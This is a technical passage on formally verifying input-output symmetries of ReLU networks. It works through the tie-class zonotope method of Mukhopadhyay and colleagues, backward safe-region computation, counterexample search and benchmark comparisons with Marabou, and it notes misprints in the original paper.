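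Verifiers for global robustness also duplicate the network. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) encodes two copies of a classifier. *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022) adds constraints between the copies, which a plain two-copy network lacks. In the swap example, the constraint h1' = h2 would reduce the bound on d1 from 0.5 to 0 without a split. Other methods avoid the loss of precision by bounding the difference between the two runs directly.

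In 2017, Katz and colleagues reported that Reluplex could verify robustness around a single input for networks with several hundred neurons, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen. They attributed this to the doubled number of neurons and to the wide input region, which leaves more neurons unstable. A symmetry check on a wide box has both problems. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also expected two copies to scale badly. They later timed Marabou on symmetry queries to compare it with their own method, which follows both runs together.

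## Following both runs forward with tie classes

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues avoid case splits by following a whole set of values through the network. Their algorithm starts with all the pairs (x, P_in x) and carries them through both copies together, one layer at a time. After each layer, the set contains every combination of values the two copies can produce, and usually some they cannot. If every member of the final set satisfies the postcondition, the symmetry holds. The full algorithm also works backward from the postcondition, but the forward half alone can prove a symmetry, as it does for the network that marks the larger of two numbers.

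### The pair as an affine region

Each set is an affine region, also called a zonotope. It has a centre c and basis vectors v1, …, vk, and contains every point

c + α1v1 + … + αkvk, with each coefficient αi between −1 and 1.

Let m be the midpoint of the input box, and let r_i be half the width of the range of input i. The starting region has the centre (m, P_in m) and one basis vector for each input,

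(r_i e_i, r_i P_in e_i),

where e_i has a 1 in place i and 0 elsewhere.

For the swap on the unit square, the components are (x1, x2, x1', x2'). The centre is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and the basis vectors are (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). The first coefficient moves x1 and x2' together, and the second moves x2 and x1' together. The region therefore contains exactly the pairs that satisfy the precondition.

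An affine layer maps an affine region exactly to another affine region, so all the imprecision comes from the ReLU layers. The algorithm multiplies each half of the centre and of every basis vector by the layer's weights, then adds the bias to both halves of the centre.

### Neurons that switch together

ReLU bends the region wherever a neuron switches between active and inactive, so the exact result is usually not an affine region. To approximate it, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues group neurons into tie classes. Two neurons, in the same copy or in different copies, are tied if their inputs have the same sign at every point of the region, so they always switch together. All neurons in a tie class are tied to one another.

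The paper gives an example with four neurons, in which the centre is (0.5, 2, 1, 1) and the basis vectors are (1, 0, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 0.5, 0). The four inputs are

0.5 + α1, 2 + α2, 1 + 0.5α2 and 1 + 2α1.

The fourth input is always twice the first, so both change sign at α1 = −0.5. The second and third inputs are always positive. This gives two tie classes, one with neurons 1 and 4 and the other with neurons 2 and 3.

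To test for ties, one lists each neuron's component in the centre and in every basis vector. For neuron 1 the list is (0.5, 1, 0), and for neuron 4 it is (1, 2, 0). Two neurons are tied exactly when one of these conditions holds:

- Both inputs are positive throughout the region.
- Both inputs are negative throughout the region.
- One neuron's list is a positive multiple of the other's.

An input may also reach zero, as long as it does not change sign. Checking the first two conditions requires only each input's range, which runs from c − (|v1| + … + |vk|) to c + (|v1| + … + |vk|), where c and the v's are now the numbers in that neuron's list. Checking the third requires comparing ratios.

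This saves a lot of work, because a direct test would solve two linear programs for every pair of neurons. The paper's largest hand-built network has 180 neurons in its first hidden layer, or 360 across the two copies, so that layer alone would need 129,240 linear programs.

The multiple has to be positive. The theorem includes this condition, but the algorithm printed in both versions of the paper checks only that the ratios are equal. Neurons with inputs z and −z have a constant ratio of −1, so they would pass as tied even though they are never active together. If z = 3, their outputs are 3 and 0. A region built by tying them, with a centre of 0, would contain only pairs of opposite numbers, such as 3 and −3, and would miss the true outputs. Anyone implementing the printed algorithm therefore needs to add a sign check.

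### Carrying the region across a ReLU layer

Once the tie classes are known, the new region takes two steps:

1. Split each basis vector by class. Each part keeps the components of one class, has 0 everywhere else, and gets its own coefficient between −1 and 1.
2. Replace the centre c by ReLU(c).

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues prove that the new region contains ReLU(x) for every x in the old one. Their proof considers each class separately. The neurons in a class are either all active or all inactive at x, and the same is true at the centre, which gives four cases.

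If the class is active at both points, its outputs equal its inputs, so the coefficients αi stay the same. If it is inactive at both, its outputs are all 0, and the coefficients become 0.

If the class switches between the centre and x, all its inputs reach 0 at the same point on the straight line from the centre to x, a fraction γ of the way along. If the class is active at the centre and inactive at x, the coefficients γαi bring its values from ReLU(c) down to 0. If it is inactive at the centre and active at x, its new centre is 0, and the coefficients (1 − γ)αi give the correct outputs. In both cases, the coefficients stay between −1 and 1.

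In the four-neuron example, α1 = −1 and α2 = 0 give the inputs (−0.5, 2, 1, −1), so the outputs are (0, 2, 1, 0). Neurons 1 and 4 have the values 0.5 and 1 at the centre and reach 0 halfway to this point, so γ = 0.5. The coefficient −0.5 gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for neuron 1 and 1 − 0.5 · 2 = 0 for neuron 4. A single coefficient can switch off both neurons because their inputs are proportional.

The construction preserves the exact proportions between such neurons but loses other information. Parts of the same basis vector in different classes no longer have to move together. The region can also contain negative outputs, which ReLU never produces. For example, neuron 1's output can range from 0 to 1.5, but the new region allows −0.5 to 1.5.

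The region also keeps basis vectors for neurons that are always inactive, although their output is always 0. Removing these vectors would be sound and shrink the region, but the paper does not mention doing so. If every neuron in a layer is active throughout the region, they form a single class and the ReLU step is exact.

### The two-input example

The network that marks the larger of two numbers, with a gain of 1000, is

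```
h1 = ReLU(1000x1 − 1000x2)
h2 = ReLU(1000x2 − 1000x1)
h3 = ReLU(1000x1 − 1000x2 − 1)
h4 = ReLU(1000x2 − 1000x1 − 1)

y1 = ReLU(h1 − h3)
y2 = ReLU(h2 − h4)
```

The second copy computes h1' to h4', y1' and y2' in the same way from x1' = x2 and x2' = x1. Carrying the starting region through the first affine layer gives the following inputs to the hidden neurons:

| Neurons | Centre | First basis vector | Second basis vector |
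|---|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2' | 0 | 500 | −500 |
| h2 and h1' | 0 | −500 | 500 |
| h3 and h4' | −1 | 500 | −500 |
| h4 and h3' | −1 | −500 | 500 |

All eight neurons are unstable because their inputs range from about −1,000 to 1,000. Only proportionality can tie them. Each row of the table is a tie class. The rows for h1 and h2 stay separate because the factor between them is −1, and the rows for h1 and h3 stay separate because their centres differ.

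The two basis vectors and four classes give eight new basis vectors, and the new centre is 0 because ReLU(−1) = 0. Splitting the first basis vector for the class of h1 and h2' gives a vector with 500 for these two neurons and 0 for the other six. In the next affine layer, h1 contributes to y1 and h2' to y2', so this vector becomes (500, 0, 0, 500), with the components in the order y1, y2, y1', y2'. The full set is:

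| Tie class | From the first basis vector | From the second basis vector |
|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2' | (500, 0, 0, 500) | (−500, 0, 0, −500) |
| h2 and h1' | (0, −500, −500, 0) | (0, 500, 500, 0) |
| h3 and h4' | (−500, 0, 0, −500) | (500, 0, 0, 500) |
| h4 and h3' | (0, 500, 500, 0) | (0, −500, −500, 0) |

The vectors in the table follow from the weights, but both versions of the paper misprint those for h1 and h2' as (500, 0, 0, −500) and (−500, 0, 0, 500). With the printed vectors, y2' − y1 could be as large as 2,000, and the proof would fail.

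In every vector, the first and fourth components are equal, and so are the second and third. Before the last ReLU, y1 is therefore tied to y2', and y2 to y1'. Splitting by these two classes produces only eight extra zero vectors, and the centre stays at 0. Throughout the final region,

y1' − y2 = 0 and y2' − y1 = 0.

This proves the symmetry without case splits, both for the paper's tolerance of 0.1 and for a tolerance of 0. The postcondition matrix in the 2021 preprint includes the output swap that the prose omits, so the calculation proves the right property.

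The region barely constrains the outputs themselves. It allows y1 to be anywhere between −2,000 and 2,000, although the real output lies between 0 and 1. The range is this wide because h1 and h3 are in different classes, so the region no longer keeps the constraint that they rise together. The wide range does not affect the symmetry proof because y2' has exactly the same error as y1.

The same cancellation occurs in any network where every neuron has a partner in the other copy that receives the same input. Partners have the same component in the centre and in every basis vector, and splitting by class preserves this. If the next layer's weights also match, its neurons are partners too. The argument applies to every layer in turn and does not depend on the width of the input region. The ratio test finds the partners, so the user does not have to specify them.

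### The usual treatment of unstable neurons

Most verifiers that use zonotopes treat unstable neurons differently. Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, describe the rule in DeepZ, their verifier from 2018. If a neuron's input z ranges from l to u, with l < 0 < u, its output becomes

λz + q + qε, where λ = u/(u − l) and q = −ul/(2(u − l)).

Here ε is a new coefficient between −1 and 1, specific to this neuron. The formula describes a strip between two parallel lines that contains the graph of ReLU, and this choice of λ minimizes the strip's area.

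The term λz keeps the output linked to the network's inputs, which tie classes do only loosely, so the rule is well suited to properties of a single run. In two copies, however, each neuron has its own ε. Suppose a neuron in each copy has the same input z between −1 and 1. The rule represents their outputs as 0.5z + 0.25 + 0.25ε and 0.5z + 0.25 + 0.25ε'. The difference between these expressions is 0.25(ε − ε'), which can be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, although the actual outputs are always equal.

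In their 2026 paper, Athavale and colleagues illustrate the same problem with two identical copies of a small network. They obtain a range of −1 to 1 because they use 0.5 for the size of the error term, whereas DeepZ's formula gives 0.25. Teuber and colleagues report that early work found two-copy networks inefficient for comparing networks because such errors accumulate in both copies, but that a later paper disputed this.

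In the gain-1000 network, each hidden neuron has an error term of about 250. The difference y2' − y1 involves four of these terms, so the bound just before the last ReLU is about 1,000, compared with 0 for tie classes.

One could combine the two approaches, although Mukhopadhyay and colleagues do not. For any positive k, ReLU(kz) = k ReLU(z). So if one unstable neuron's input is always k times another's, the two can share one ε, and the first neuron's whole expression is k times the second's. For the gain-1000 network, the differences would still be exactly 0, and the range of y1 just before the last ReLU would shrink from [−2,000, 2,000] to [−500, 501].

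### Growth and pruning of the basis

Splitting k basis vectors among t tie classes gives kt vectors, according to the preprint's appendix, and the next ReLU layer multiplies the number again. The hand-built network with ten inputs starts with 10 basis vectors. Its first hidden layer has 180 tie classes, which gives 1,800 vectors, but only 360 are non-zero because each neuron compares only two inputs. Splitting those 360 among the second hidden layer's 90 classes gives 32,400 vectors, but again only 360 are non-zero.

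According to the preprint, the tool also removes linearly dependent vectors after the tie-class step, using singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the independent directions in a set of vectors. The preprint describes this in one sentence, and the 2022 version does not mention it. Neither explains how to lengthen the remaining vectors.

The lengths of the basis vectors matter for soundness. In the gain-1000 network, the class of h1 and h2' has two linearly dependent basis vectors, one with 500 for both neurons and the other with −500. If the tool deleted one of them, the region would limit h1 to 500, but the input (1, 0) gives 1,000. The correct replacement for the two is a single vector with 1,000 for both neurons, which describes the same set.

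A similar rule works in general. We can choose independent vectors that span the same space as the old ones and write each old vector as a combination of them. We then multiply each new vector by the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients in these combinations. The resulting region contains the old one and has no more basis vectors than there are neurons in the two copies of the layer. It can be larger than the old region, but any two components that were equal in every old vector are equal in every new one. Apart from rounding, pruning this way therefore preserves an exact proof of symmetry.

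When the neurons in a class have proportional inputs, the class's basis vectors are all parallel, so pruning can replace them exactly with one vector. In the ten-input network, this reduces the 360 vectors after the first hidden layer to 180.

### Negated inputs

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cover only permutations, but their method extends to sign flips with almost no change. The derivation below is not in their paper. The formula for the starting region already works for any signed permutation. If P_in negates an input, that input's basis vector has opposite signs in the two halves, and so does its midpoint. The tie-class test and the containment theorem apply to any affine region, so every later step stays the same. A sign flip in P_out affects only the postcondition.

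Take f(x1, x2) = (ReLU(x1), ReLU(−x1)), where negating x1 should swap the outputs, and let x1 lie between −1 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 1. The starting region has

- centre (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5)
- basis vectors (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5).

After the affine layer, the neuron inputs are α1 and −α1 in the first copy and −α1 and α1 in the second, so the first neuron of each copy is tied to the second neuron of the other. Splitting gives (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, −1, −1, 0) with a centre of 0, so y1' − y2 and y2' − y1 are both exactly 0.

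For the ACAS Xu network with a previous clear-of-conflict advisory, the starting region would have five basis vectors with ten components each. On the largest box from *Reluplex*, the basis vectors for the bearing and the heading each have π in the first half and −π in the second, and both angles are 0 at the centre. The midpoint and half-width of the distance are both 30,380 feet, and the half-width has the same sign in both halves of its basis vector.

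Normalisation can add an offset, which moves only the second half of the centre. For the bearing with a mean of 0.2 and a range of 4, the corresponding component decreases by 0.1.

### Ties in trained networks

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues expect the method to work well for networks with a lot of inherent symmetry, because larger tie classes mean fewer basis vectors and a more precise region. But for unstable neurons, a tie requires exact proportionality, so approximate symmetry is not enough.

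Consider a neuron in the first hidden layer with weights w and bias b, and another neuron of the same network with weights w̃ and bias b̃. The input of the second neuron in the mirrored run is w̃ · P_in x + b̃. If both neurons are unstable, they are tied across the two runs only if, for some positive k,

P_inᵀ w̃ = k w and b̃ = k b.

With ten inputs, these are eleven equations with one free variable, k. Trained weights almost never satisfy all of them exactly, so most unstable neurons are alone in their class.

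Suppose the weight of x1 in the first ramp (h1 and h3) of the gain-1000 network is 1000.5 instead of 1000. The list for h1 is now (0.25, 500.25, −500), while the list for h2' is still (0, 500, −500). These lists are no longer proportional, and neither are those of the other three pairs, so the eight neurons form eight separate classes. The table gives bounds on the difference between matching outputs just before the last ReLU.

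| Weight of x1 in the first ramp | Largest real difference | Bound from tie classes | Bound from separate error terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0 | 0 | about 1,000 |
| 1000.5 | 0.5 | about 4,001 | about 1,000 |

The usual zonotope treatment gives a poor bound in both cases, but the bound hardly depends on whether the weights match exactly. With the altered weight, the symmetry holds for a tolerance of 0.5, but the forward half of the method cannot prove it.

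Even exact symmetry of the function does not guarantee ties. Bollig's maximum network,

ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2),

is exactly invariant under the swap, but its neurons do not have partners. In the swapped run, the first neuron has the input x2 − x1, which is −1 times its input in the original run, so the two are not tied. On the unit square, the tie-class region allows the two outputs to differ by up to 4, or by up to 3 if one removes the vectors for neurons that are always inactive. Tracking a separate range for each neuron gives a bound of 2, and DeepZ's rule gives 0.5.

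Neurons that never switch are less sensitive to the weights. Those active throughout the region share one class, those inactive throughout share another, and a small change in the weights usually doesn't move a neuron out of its class. The method can therefore still give useful bounds for a trained network on a narrow region where few neurons are unstable. On a wide region, such as the whole range of bearings, many neurons are likely to be unstable.

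Even if the weights match exactly, rounding can break ties by making two ratios that should be equal differ in the last digit. The gain-1000 example avoids this because it involves only numbers that floating-point arithmetic represents exactly. An implementation could accept ratios that agree within a small margin, but it would also need to enlarge the region to cover the mismatch, because the containment theorem assumes exact proportionality. Singh and colleagues handle rounding in DeepZ by giving every coefficient of the affine region a lower and an upper limit, rounded outward. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues describe no such precaution, and their proofs concern exact arithmetic.

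## Working backward from the postcondition and searching for counterexamples

The forward half of the algorithm by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues handles near-symmetries poorly because unstable neurons in a trained network are rarely tied. The other half works backward from the postcondition. For each layer, it computes a safe region, a set of values certain to lead to acceptable outputs. The symmetry holds if the forward region lies inside the safe region for at least one layer.

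A network with a single neuron shows how this can help. Take

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + 1.05x2 − 1)

on the unit square, and suppose it should be invariant under the swap with a tolerance of 0.1. The neuron's inputs in the two copies are

z = x1 + 1.05x2 − 1 and z' = 1.05x1 + x2 − 1.

The outputs never differ by more than 0.05, so the property is true. But both neurons are unstable and their inputs are not proportional. After the ReLU, the forward region allows the outputs to differ by up to 2.05, so the forward half alone cannot prove the property.

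### Pulling the safe outputs back

The safe region at the output is the convex polytope that the postcondition describes, here −0.1 ≤ y' − y ≤ 0.1. In general it has the form Ly ≤ u, where y is now the vector of both copies' outputs and each row of L holds the coefficients of one inequality. Pulling the region back through a layer means finding every input that the layer maps into the region.

For an affine layer y = Ax + b, one substitutes and gets

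LAx ≤ u − Lb.

This is another convex polytope with the same number of inequalities, and the step loses nothing.

ReLU is harder. Call a region in which no component changes sign a quadrant, whatever the number of dimensions. Within one quadrant, ReLU sets the negative components to 0 and keeps the others, which is a linear map, so the pullback is again a polytope. But k neurons have 2^k quadrants, and each can contribute its own piece. The example has four:

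| Signs of the inputs | Condition for a safe output |
|---|---|
| z ≥ 0 and z' ≥ 0 | z and z' differ by at most 0.1 |
| z ≥ 0 and z' ≤ 0 | z ≤ 0.1 |
| z ≤ 0 and z' ≥ 0 | z' ≤ 0.1 |
| z ≤ 0 and z' ≤ 0 | none |

The two copies of the hand-built ten-input network have 20 output neurons in total, so the last ReLU layer alone could produce about a million pieces. The layer before it has 180 neurons. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the same reason for approximating such pullbacks instead of computing them exactly.

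### Keeping two polytopes

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues keep only two polytopes. The first is the part of the original polytope where every component is at least 0, so ReLU changes nothing. The second should cover as much of the remaining safe region as possible, and they build it using only linear algebra, without calling a solver.

Dropping the other pieces cannot produce a false proof, because every value that remains still leads to an acceptable output. The method may miss a proof, however, because it is harder for the forward region to fit inside a smaller safe region.

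If the polytope contains 0, every input with no positive component is safe, because ReLU maps it to 0. The extra piece extends this region to x ≤ η, where η has one non-negative limit for each neuron. These inputs produce outputs between 0 and η, so η is valid if the polytope contains every y with 0 ≤ y ≤ η.

To choose η, the method takes one inequality at a time and finds the limits with the largest product that still satisfy it. It then keeps the smallest limit found for each neuron. The 2022 version of the paper gives a two-neuron example:

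x1 + 2x2 ≤ 2 and 2x1 + x2 ≤ 2.

The first inequality gives the limits (1, 0.5) and the second gives (0.5, 1), so η = (0.5, 0.5). The two polytopes miss some safe inputs. For example, (0.8, −1) becomes (0.8, 0), which satisfies both inequalities, but (0.8, −1) is in neither polytope because −1 is negative and 0.8 exceeds 0.5.

This calculation gives each term of an inequality an equal share of the right-hand side. The derivation in the preprint's appendix assumes that all coefficients are positive, which is never true of a symmetry postcondition. For y' − y ≤ 0.1, equal shares would give a limit of 0.05 for y' and −0.05 for y. The opposite inequality swaps these limits, so η would be (−0.05, −0.05), which is sound but covers less than x ≤ 0.

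A simple repair is to ignore the negative coefficients, because the outputs they multiply can be as low as 0 and then give no help. The limits become 0.1 for both neurons. The safe region before the ReLU is then the union of

- the non-negative piece: z ≥ 0, z' ≥ 0 and |z' − z| ≤ 0.1
- the extra piece: z ≤ 0.1 and z' ≤ 0.1.

These two polytopes cover all four rows of the table, so in this case the approximation loses nothing.

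If the polytope does not contain 0, the method uses the exact pullback for the quadrant that contains the centre of the forward region. At least part of the forward region must lie in that quadrant. For example, if the polytope is 1 ≤ x1 + x2 ≤ 2 and the centre is (−0.5, 1.2), ReLU sets x1 to 0 in the centre's quadrant, so the extra piece is x1 ≤ 0 and 1 ≤ x2 ≤ 2. The method drops the corresponding piece with x2 ≤ 0. The polytope at the output always contains 0, because two outputs of 0 always satisfy a symmetry, but polytopes further back may not.

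### The inclusion test

Inclusion at a single layer is enough for a proof, even if the test fails at every other layer. The forward region at that layer contains every pair of values that the two copies can produce there, and every pair in the safe region leads to acceptable outputs.

Testing inclusion in a union of two polytopes is awkward because each point may lie in either one. If a point lies outside the extra piece x ≤ η, it must exceed η_i for at least one neuron i. For each neuron i, the test therefore checks that all points of the forward region with x_i ≥ η_i lie in the non-negative piece. For each inequality defining that piece, it solves a linear program to find the worst value that any such point can reach. The variables are the coefficients of the forward region, which range from −1 to 1, and the only other constraint is x_i ≥ η_i.

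The example needs eight of these programs, four for each neuron. For the points with z ≥ 0.1, solving them shows that z' is at least 0.0525 and that z' − z lies between about −0.048 and 0.045. All these points are in the non-negative piece. The results for z' ≥ 0.1 are the same with z and z' exchanged. This proves the tolerance of 0.1 just before the ReLU, although the forward region after the ReLU allowed a difference of 2.05.

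If the extra piece came from the centre's quadrant, a plane such as x1 = 0 in the example above separates the two polytopes. The test checks that the points on each side of the plane lie in the polytope on that side. This can succeed only if the forward region stays within the two quadrants, apart from their boundaries. Two neurons that switch independently produce four sign patterns, while tied neurons switch together and produce only two.

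### Why only one polytope goes further back

Passing both polytopes back would double their number at every layer, because each would split in two at the next ReLU. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues use both for the test at the current layer, then pass back only the non-negative piece. The number of inequalities describing this piece grows slowly. For the ten-input network, it is 20 at the output, 40 before the last ReLU, 220 before the second hidden layer's ReLU and 580 before the first's.

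However, the non-negative piece is restrictive because it requires every neuron in its layer to have a non-negative input. Once the method passes this piece back, a test at an earlier layer can succeed only if no later neuron has a negative input anywhere in the forward region.

The hand-built networks with three or more inputs fail this condition. When one number is clearly the largest, its output neuron receives an input of 1 and the others receive negative inputs. The test just before the last ReLU also fails for any tolerance η below 1, because the negative inputs rule out the non-negative piece and the input of 1 exceeds η. Any proof for these networks must therefore come from the forward region at the output. The paper's networks have three ReLU layers, so keeping every piece would have produced only eight polytopes, but it would have required a more complicated inclusion test.

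### Searching for a counterexample

A failed inclusion test produces a witness, a point in the forward region but outside the safe region. The witness may be spurious, either because the forward region is too large and no input produces these values, or because the values lead to acceptable outputs but lie in a piece that the method dropped from the safe region.

To find out, the algorithm looks for inputs that lead close to the witness. Finding them exactly would again mean searching exponentially many quadrants, so Mukhopadhyay and colleagues go back one layer at a time and use random samples:

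1. Draw random coefficients between −1 and 1, about 10,000 sets in the prototype. Each set gives a point in the forward region of the previous layer.
2. Note which components of the point are negative. With these signs fixed, the step to the next layer is an affine map.
3. Adjust the coefficients to bring the result as close to the witness as their limits allow.
4. Run the adjusted point through the real layer, and discard it if it lands further than a chosen distance D from the witness.

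The surviving points become the targets for the preceding layer. Errors accumulate across layers, so the algorithm starts by dividing D by the number of layers. Large weights can still magnify a small error, and a candidate may end up far from the original witness.

This does not affect soundness, because the algorithm finally runs every candidate forward through both copies. The starting region contains only genuine pairs (x, P_in x), so a candidate whose outputs differ by more than M refutes the symmetry. If the backward search leaves no candidates, or if every candidate's outputs differ by at most M, the algorithm returns "inconclusive".

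With a tolerance of 0.04, for example, the single-neuron network fails the inclusion test. The witness has z = 0.04 and z' ≈ 0.088, and comes from an input near (1, 0.038). The network outputs about 0.040 on that input and 0.088 on the swapped input, so the violation is real.

### Why the result can be inconclusive

The method is sound but incomplete. It may fail to prove a true property because the forward region is too large or the safe region too small, and it may fail to refute a false one because the random search misses every violation. An "inconclusive" result, which the prototype returned for several trained networks, therefore does not indicate whether the symmetry holds.

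Two output neurons are enough to cause this. Take again the slightly asymmetric version of the swap example,

f(x1, x2) = (ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(1.01x2 − x1)),

whose smallest valid tolerance under the swap is 0.01. A check with tolerance 0.1 should pass easily. But no unstable neuron has an exact partner, so the forward region at the output allows differences of up to 2.01. Before the ReLU, the input (1, 0.5) gives 0.5 and −0.495 in one copy and −0.5 and 0.51 in the other. The non-negative piece excludes these values because two are negative, and the extra piece excludes them because two exceed 0.1. Both tests fail, and no counterexample exists.

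### The proposed refinement

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues suggest using spurious counterexamples to improve the approximations and then trying again. A spurious counterexample could indicate which ReLU neuron to split to tighten the forward region, or which piece to add to the safe region. They did not implement this, and they note that it would require sets of affine regions and polytopes at every layer.

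In the example with two outputs, adding pieces would prove the tolerance of 0.1 without splitting a neuron. The failed point (1, 0.5) has one active neuron in each copy. One can add the exact pullback for that quadrant, which requires the two active inputs to differ by at most 0.1, and the matching pullback for the mirror-image quadrant. Every other point of the forward region has |x1 − x2| < 0.01, so all its neuron inputs are below 0.1 and the extra piece already covers it.

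Splitting is less convenient with affine regions. Cutting the unit square along x1 = x2 gives two triangles, but an affine region is always symmetric about its centre, so it cannot be a triangle. An implementation would have to enclose each triangle in a larger affine region or add constraints on the coefficients.

Nobody appears to have published an implementation of this refinement for symmetry, but later verifiers use similar ideas for other properties. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, use spurious counterexamples to choose which neuron to split in α,β-CROWN. They look for neurons that strongly affect the bound and whose relaxation is loose at the counterexample. Suppose one neuron's input ranges from −2 to 18 and another's from −4 to 4, and the counterexample gives them inputs of 8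 and 0. The upper line of the triangle relaxation is then too high by 1 for the first neuron and by 2 for the second. If both neurons affect the bound equally, the second is the better one to split, even though its range is narrower.

Li and colleagues tested this on the robustness of image classifiers. Compared with a standard splitting rule, it reduced the average number of branches from 1,699 to 8 on a deep network, but increased it from 33,533 to 52,884 on a wide one, where a few hard cases dominated the average. They left out ACAS Xu because splitting the input ranges already works well with so few inputs.

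PREMAP, by Zhang and colleagues, is the closest method to the backward half. They also build a safe region from polytopes, but they repeatedly split the input region, along input ranges or at neurons, and combine the safe polytopes from all the parts. They choose splits to increase the volume covered, not to remove a particular spurious counterexample. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) made the method faster and extended it to convolutional networks.

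A symmetry postcondition is a polytope, so one could in principle apply PREMAP to a two-copy network to obtain a lower bound on the share of inputs for which the symmetry holds. For the ramp network with a weight of 1000.5, all violations lie in about 0.2% of the square. A lower bound close to 99.8% would be more informative about that network than a single counterexample.

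## Experiments with the tie-class method

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues compared a Python prototype of their algorithm with Marabou, which they ran on two copies of each network. Each network takes n numbers between 0 and 1, with n from 3 to 10, and has n outputs. The output in the position of the largest input should be 1 and the others 0. The property is that rotating the inputs by one place rotates the outputs by one place, within a tolerance M.

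Each network with n inputs has three layers, with 2n(n − 1), n(n − 1) and n ReLU neurons. The total is 3n² − 2n, which is 21 neurons for three inputs and 280 for ten. All runs used a six-core laptop processor.

### Hand-built networks

One set of networks has weights chosen by hand, which extend the gain-1000 network from two inputs to n. For every ordered pair of inputs, three neurons compute a ramp r_ij. It is 0 if x_i is at most x_j, and 1 if x_i is larger by at least 0.001. Output i is

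ReLU(2 · (sum of r_ij over all j ≠ i) − 2n + 3).

If x_i clearly exceeds all n − 1 other inputs, the output is 2(n − 1) − 2n + 3 = 1. If it clearly exceeds all but one, the output is 0 when the remaining ramp is below 0.5, because the expression inside the ReLU is then at most 0. When the two largest inputs differ by less than 0.0005, every output is 0, which misses the target but does not break the symmetry.

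Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also made a false property by rotating the inputs but not the outputs. The table gives the times in seconds.

| Inputs | Neurons | True property, prototype | True property, Marabou | False property, prototype | False property, Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | 0.074 | 4.833 | 0.048 | 0.187 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.112 | timeout | 0.074 | 0.202 |
| 5 | 65 | 0.163 | timeout | 0.132 | 0.267 |
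| 6 | 96 | 0.269 | timeout | 0.233 | 0.603 |
| 7 | 133 | 0.493 | timeout | 0.422 | 1.085 |
| 8 | 176 | 0.911 | timeout | 0.809 | 71.89 |
| 9 | 225 | 1.477 | timeout | 1.508 | 5.011 |
| 10 | 280 | 2.276 | timeout | 2.157 | 29.09 |

The prototype proved the true property in all eight cases, while Marabou finished only the smallest. Marabou's stated time limit was 100 seconds, and the runs that timed out lasted between 100 and 184 seconds.

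These networks suit tie classes because rotating the inputs turns each comparison between two inputs into the comparison between their neighbours. Every neuron therefore has an exact partner in the other copy, and the differences cancel. The published tables do not give the tolerance for these runs, but it hardly matters for the prototype because the cancellation proves M = 0, apart from rounding.

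The same networks are very hard for a solver that splits cases. The first-layer neurons switch where x_i − x_j equals −0.001, 0 or 0.001. These planes cut the input box into n! · C_n pieces, where C_n is the nth Catalan number (1, 2, 5, 14 and so on). That makes 30 pieces for three inputs, 336 for four and about 61 billion for ten. A solver can sometimes settle many pieces at once, but only with tight bounds, and its bounds are very loose on such steep ramps.

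Each split also takes longer as the network grows. Marabou made about 11,000 splits before timing out with four inputs, but only about 400 with ten, so the average time per split rose from 9 milliseconds to 0.4 seconds.

The false property is a much easier test. Whenever the largest input leads by at least 0.001, one output is 1, and rotating the inputs moves that 1 to another position. With ten inputs, the probability that a random point has such a lead is 0.999^10, or about 99%, so almost any input is a counterexample for any tolerance below 1. The prototype took about as long to refute the false property as to prove the true one, which suggests that it spent most of its time on propagation rather than search.

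### Trained networks

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then trained networks of the same sizes on random inputs and the correct outputs. They checked each network with five tolerances from 0.1 to 0.9, for a total of 40 queries. They also recorded the share of test inputs that satisfied the property.

| Inputs | Test inputs that pass, M = 0.1 | Test inputs that pass, M = 0.9 | Prototype | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
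| 3 | 94.0% | 100% | 2 counterexamples, 3 inconclusive | 3 counterexamples, 2 proofs |
| 4 | 98.3% | 100% | 5 counterexamples, 0.06–0.12 s | 5 counterexamples, 0.4–0.5 s |
| 5 | 97.1% | 99.9% | 5 counterexamples, 0.2 s | 5 counterexamples, 0.7–21 s |
| 6 | 98.0% | 99.7% | 5 counterexamples, 0.01–0.02 s | 5 counterexamples, 3 s |
| 7 | 87.5% | 99.5% | 5 counterexamples, 0.01–1.2 s | 5 counterexamples, 6–114 s |
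| 8 | 65.7% | 75.6% | 5 counterexamples, 0.01–1.6 s | 5 counterexamples, 43–45 s |
| 9 | 58.4% | 98.4% | 5 counterexamples, 1.2–2.2 s | 5 timeouts |
| 10 | 20.8% | 62.3% | 5 counterexamples, 4 s | 5 timeouts |

The preprint gives the size of the nine-input network as 255 instead of 225, and the 2022 version has the same error. The preprint also lists the tolerance 0.5 three times for ten inputs. The last two should presumably be 0.7 and 0.9, as for the other networks, because the share of inputs that pass keeps rising.

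In total, the prototype found 37 counterexamples, was inconclusive three times and proved no properties. Marabou found 28 counterexamples, proved two properties and timed out ten times. The prototype was faster on every query with four or more inputs, and often much faster. With seven inputs and a tolerance of 0.9, for example, it took 1.2 seconds and Marabou took 114.

All the prototype's proofs are for hand-built networks. On trained networks, its advantage is that it refutes properties faster. Its lack of proofs for trained networks is unsurprising, since their neurons rarely match exactly enough to be tied. Marabou's two proofs are for three inputs with tolerances of 0.7 and 0.9, and those tolerances are too loose to guarantee any decision.

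Some of the larger networks had also not learned the task well. For the ten-input network, 37.7% of the test inputs violated even the tolerance of 0.9. On each of these, the network must miss the correct output by more than 0.45 for either the input or its rotation. If the test inputs are spread evenly over the box, rotating them does not change their distribution, so the network must make an error of that size on at least 19% of inputs. A random sample of ten test inputs would have a 99% chance of including a violation.

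### The collision benchmark of 2022

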